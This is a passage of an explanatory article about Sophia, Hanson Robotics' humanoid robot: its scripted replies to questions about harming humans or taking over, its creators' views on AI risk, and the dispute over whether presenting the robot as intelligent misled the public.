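Later in 2016, the company showed Sophia at Converge, a Wall Street Journal conference in Hong Kong. In an interview there, the robot said, "No I don't want that anymore, now I like humans." Inverse's *Sophia the Humanoid Robot Says She Doesn't Want to Kill Humans ... "Anymore"* treated this as if the robot had learned that people don't take such jokes lightly. More likely, a writer added the reply once the question became predictable. The word "anymore" is odd because it implies that Sophia used to want people dead, when it had never wanted anything.

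The robot joked about the threat at a technology event in Singapore in 2017. It delighted its audience by saying, "I promise I will be nice; well, mostly," according to GovTech Singapore's *Soulful Robots*.

That October, Andrew Ross Sorkin of CNBC interviewed Sophia on stage at an investment conference in Riyadh. The robot named wisdom, kindness and compassion as the values behind its AI. When Sorkin said that everyone wanted to prevent a bad future, Sophia answered, "You've been reading too much Elon Musk. And watching too many Hollywood movies." It added that it would be nice to him if he was nice to it, and that he should treat it as "a smart input output system". Shead, who covered the interview for Business Insider, found the delivery "rather creepy". Sorkin doesn't mention Musk or films in the part that circulated on Twitter, so Sophia's line about them looks prepared.

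Musk replied the same evening: "Just feed it The Godfather movies as input. What's the worst that could happen?" (Korosec, 2017, *Elon Musk Just Got Trolled by an AI Bot*). The joke works because it takes the robot's description of itself literally. A system that only turns inputs into outputs will be about as nice as the material people give it. Hanson said much the same a year later, when Jewell asked him about biased algorithms: "Computers will learn what you feed them."

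Two days after the Riyadh interview, the technologist Kriti Sharma complained in Fortune (2017) about people who use robots to "scaremonger society" into thinking a takeover is inevitable. The complaint fits the 2016 video better than the Riyadh interview, where the robot made fun of that fear.

Sophia also appeared on stage that year with Arnold Schwarzenegger, who played the killer robot in the *Terminator* films, at a technology forum in Ukraine. In the part of the script that Riccio reproduces, Sophia complains that everybody asks whether it is going to destroy the world. Schwarzenegger says that dramatizing a problem helps people prevent it, and Sophia asks why he couldn't have given people a positive future in the first place. When he asks whether robots might become dangerous, Sophia says that AI can do good or harm depending on how people use it, that developers should attend to its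 ethics, and that the public should learn how it works.

This is Sophia's fullest known answer on the subject, and Riccio credits the script to the company's writing team. It still leaves out the danger of a system pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend.

Edwards, whose questions in Lisbon that November were unplanned, got a much vaguer reply. He asked whether it was true that the robot had once said it would kill all humans. It began its answer with "The point is" and said that it was full of human wisdom and had "only the purest altruistic intentions", so he had best treat it as such. The reply neither admits nor denies the earlier remark, but it may not have been a deliberate evasion. "The point is" can open a reply to almost any question, and the advice on how to treat the robot resembles what Sorkin had heard the month before. A writer had probably stored the reply for a range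 of questions about whether Sophia was dangerous.

In February 2018 the Indian television presenter Rajiv Makhani asked the robot, before an audience of more than 600 in Hyderabad, why it had wanted to kill the human race. Reports of its answer differ. The Hindu (2018) quoted it as saying "My joke bombed though", while the news agency IANS quoted "It was a bad joke" and a further remark about the human sense of humour. In both versions the robot called the line a joke. It probably was one, though a writer or Hanson would have made it. Asked in the same session whether machines would take over, the robot talked about humans and robots living in symbiosis. Hanson, on stage with it, told the audience that this was a wordy way of saying no.

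By the time Sophia appeared at a PricewaterhouseCoopers summit in Beijing, also in 2018, the writers had worked the question's familiarity into the script. It begins "Oh, that question again!" and then calls for a big smile. Sophia says that robots must support and work with humans to thrive, that Hollywood films may be spreading the fear, and that "we robots" don't think about destroying the world. The robot suggests that it would be better to ask humans, who program it.

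Blaming Hollywood was only partly fair. Films had made the question familiar, which is probably why Hanson thought of asking it. But if Riccio is right about who wrote the provocative lines and why, the company had used the same fear of robots to get attention before it had Sophia complain about it.

Over time, the replies moved roughly from joking about the threat, to reassurance, to blaming films and the people who watch them. The order wasn't strict, since the robot was already blaming Hollywood in Riyadh, four months before it said in Hyderabad that it had been joking. The robot's writers seem to have kept a stock of answers and used whichever suited the event. The most down-to-earth answer came in Kochi in February 2019. exchange4media's *IAA World Congress* (2019) quotes the robot as saying that it didn't always understand why humans were afraid of it, since "I can be defeated by a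 glass of water."

### What Hanson and Goertzel said themselves

Hanson's own statements express more worry about AI than his robot's do. In his dissertation, which Riccio quotes, he wrote that at 16 he had decided his purpose was "to build the compassionate machine". He took the idea partly from Philip K. Dick's novel *VALIS*, in which a benevolent intelligence tries to rescue humanity and a small girl named Sophia is its messiah. He told Jewell that the robot was a big step toward "friendly machines that care for humans", but also that some kinds of superintelligence might not serve the survival of life on Earth. He said AI "may become dangerous" if people failed to give it good values.

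Goertzel held a milder version of the same view. He told Lex Fridman that he was an optimist by temperament but had to give some probability to "nasty outcomes", because nobody can predict what a machine ten times as smart as its makers will do, just as his dog can't predict what he will do tomorrow. He hoped to improve the odds by having early AI systems learn compassion from people while doing kind things alongside them, as children do.

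The line about reading too much Elon Musk mocked a worry that both men shared to some degree. They disagreed with Musk more about the remedy and how pessimistic to be than about whether there was a danger. Viewers could not have known this from the Riyadh interview.

Goertzel and Hanson described Sophia very differently. "None of this is what I would call AGI", Goertzel told The Verge (2017) that November, though he thought the way it combined perception, movement and dialogue was cutting-edge. He told Fridman it was a "lovable theatrical robot". Hanson had told a talk-show host earlier in 2017 that it was "basically alive", a statement The Verge called "grossly misleading". He says in The Wall Street Journal's *The Robot Revolution* (2018) that his company is building "the AI architecture for genuine love". Goertzel's explanation was that Hanson is an artist who speaks off the cuff and doesn't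 always agree with himself.

Hanson Robotics later settled on a description somewhere between them. Its web page about Sophia, written in the robot's voice, calls it a "hybrid human-AI intelligence" and a "human-crafted science fiction character". The page says that no AI is nearly as smart as a human, "not even mine", which is candid about Sophia but out of date as a general claim.

The same page says that Sophia may have "a rudimentary form of consciousness", based on a test of Phi. Phi, a quantity from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, roughly measures how far a system's parts work as a whole rather than separately. A Phi score is evidence of consciousness only if that theory is correct, which many researchers doubt, and the page doesn't mention this.

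### The dispute over honesty

On 4 January 2018 Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, tweeted about Business Insider's latest interview with Sophia. He wrote that the robot was to AI "as prestidigitation is to real magic", according to Ghosh in *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*. He proposed calling it "Potemkin AI" or "Wizard-of-Oz AI" and told the outlet that it was "complicit in this scam". The Daily Dot reports that when someone replied from Sophia's Twitter account that the robot was "a bit hurt", LeCun's answer included the words "It's not hurt. It's a puppet."

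Goertzel told Ghosh that he had never pretended Sophia was close to human-level intelligence, and that neither Facebook nor Google had anything of the kind. He accused LeCun of calling his own narrow AI "real AI" while refusing to call Sophia's the same. He was right that face tracking and chatbots are AI in the ordinary sense. But LeCun was objecting to the impression the robot made, and Goertzel had conceded much of this. Wikipedia's article on Sophia quotes him as saying that people who see "a beautiful smiling robot face" get the feeling that AGI may be "nearby and viable". He meant this as a point in Sophia's favor, though he admitted it was "not ideal" that some people thought the robot had human-level intelligence.

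His other replies were weaker. He said that Facebook had used machine learning to spread Russian propaganda. Ghosh thought this was exaggerated, and it would not make Sophia's presentation any more honest even if it were true. He also attributed the criticism to jealousy. Two years later, he gave Fridman a better reason for it. He said that as an outsider he would "probably have been very annoyed" at Sophia too, because anyone raising money to build AGI would face people who thought it already existed.

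Goertzel argued that candor makes little difference. He had published accounts of the three control systems and urged the company to be more open. Hanson didn't object, but told him that people wouldn't care how the robot worked because they wanted the illusion. Goertzel came to agree. His best evidence is that some visitors went on believing in the Philip K. Dick android even after meeting its operator.

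That was one informal test on people who had just enjoyed a conversation. But if the result holds generally, publishing an explanation isn't enough, since the company knows that many people will go on misunderstanding what they see. In his 2018 post, Goertzel asked whether the makers had a duty to do more, and called such questions "somewhat peripheral". He discussed the issue more fully with Fridman, asking whether it is right to keep fooling people who want to be fooled. He thought it was if the purpose was good. A sick patient might respond better to a warm robot nurse, even if the patient thought it more compassionate than it was. He objected to a door-to-door sales robot that used its human looks to cheat people. Sophia's work fell between these two cases, since the robot cheated nobody but did advertise Huawei phones and Etihad Airways.

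Riccio defended Sophia as art. He admitted that the scripts undermine the claims made for its AI, and asked himself whether he was "complicit in the ruse". He answered that Sophia is a performance, and that judging it by the standards of the best AI misses the point. In 2018, Hanson similarly called the robot "simultaneously real and a work of aspirational fiction".

The defense works for anyone who knows they are watching a performance. Theatregoers know this, but many people who came across the CNBC clip or heard "basically alive" on television did not. Riccio also writes that educating the public about AI was one of Sophia's main jobs, and teaching requires a kind of accuracy that acting does not. In response to criticism of Sophia's AI, he wrote a speech for the robot to give at CogX, a London conference in June 2018, which included the question of what made an emotion true or false.

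The AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson objected instead to the citizenship that Saudi Arabia announced for Sophia in October 2017. She told The Verge (2017) that it offered people "a supposed equal you can turn on and off", and asked how the idea of a citizen they could buy would affect them. Riccio calls the citizenship a publicity stunt with no legal force. He reports that the company kept the title despite objections from its women writers, and gave the robot new lines about women's rights and other causes.

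### What the attention was worth

The company had a financial reason to keep the illusion going. Riccio calls Sophia its "cash cow". The company charged $30,000 to $50,000 for an appearance of one to three days, and a commercial brought in $200,000 to $350,000. Each robot cost $200,000 to $250,000 to build, and four or five of them were touring before the pandemic. At those rates, the company would have recovered the cost of building a new Sophia in four to nine appearances, or in one or two commercials, not counting staff and travel.

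Riccio says that the writers' two jobs, developing the character and writing event scripts that brought in money, often conflicted. A client paying for a celebrity robot would hardly want it to explain on stage that somebody had typed its famous threat. This helps explain why the company let the robot joke about the line instead of correcting it, but it doesn't show that anyone planned the 2016 exchange for profit, because the fees came later.

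Hanson Robotics republished some of the unflattering coverage. Its site carries the Wall Street Journal item that gives Hanson's remark about love, followed by LeCun's comparison of Sophia to a puppet. It also carries *Viral Robot Sophia Says She's a 'Fan' of Dating Apps* (Guzman, 2019), which introduces the robot as famous for "once threatening to destroy humankind". Guzman says twice that a human operator had received the topics in advance, while most of the 2016 coverage included no such disclosure.

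### Sophia in 2025 and 2026

The robot is still performing, and appeared at a concert in Hong Kong in June 2026. Riccio describes it singing a Björk song at the city's Clockenflap festival in 2016. A documentary about the robot came out in 2025.

In May 2025, the company's page about Sophia described the robot as a research platform, a character and a United Nations "Innovation Ambassador". A biography that Rhodes House in Oxford posted for a 2023 event uses much of the same language and goes straight from the SXSW debut to Sophia's career as a "much-sought-after media personality".

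Agents who sell Sophia's appearances are less careful. In August 2026 London Speaker Bureau Asia was advertising a robot that "possesses superhuman intelligence" and has "thousands of facial expressions". Hanson Robotics didn't write that listing, and its own page contradicts the claim about intelligence. The listing doesn't mention the 2016 exchange, but it gives "Will robots take over the world?" as a subject Sophia has discussed.
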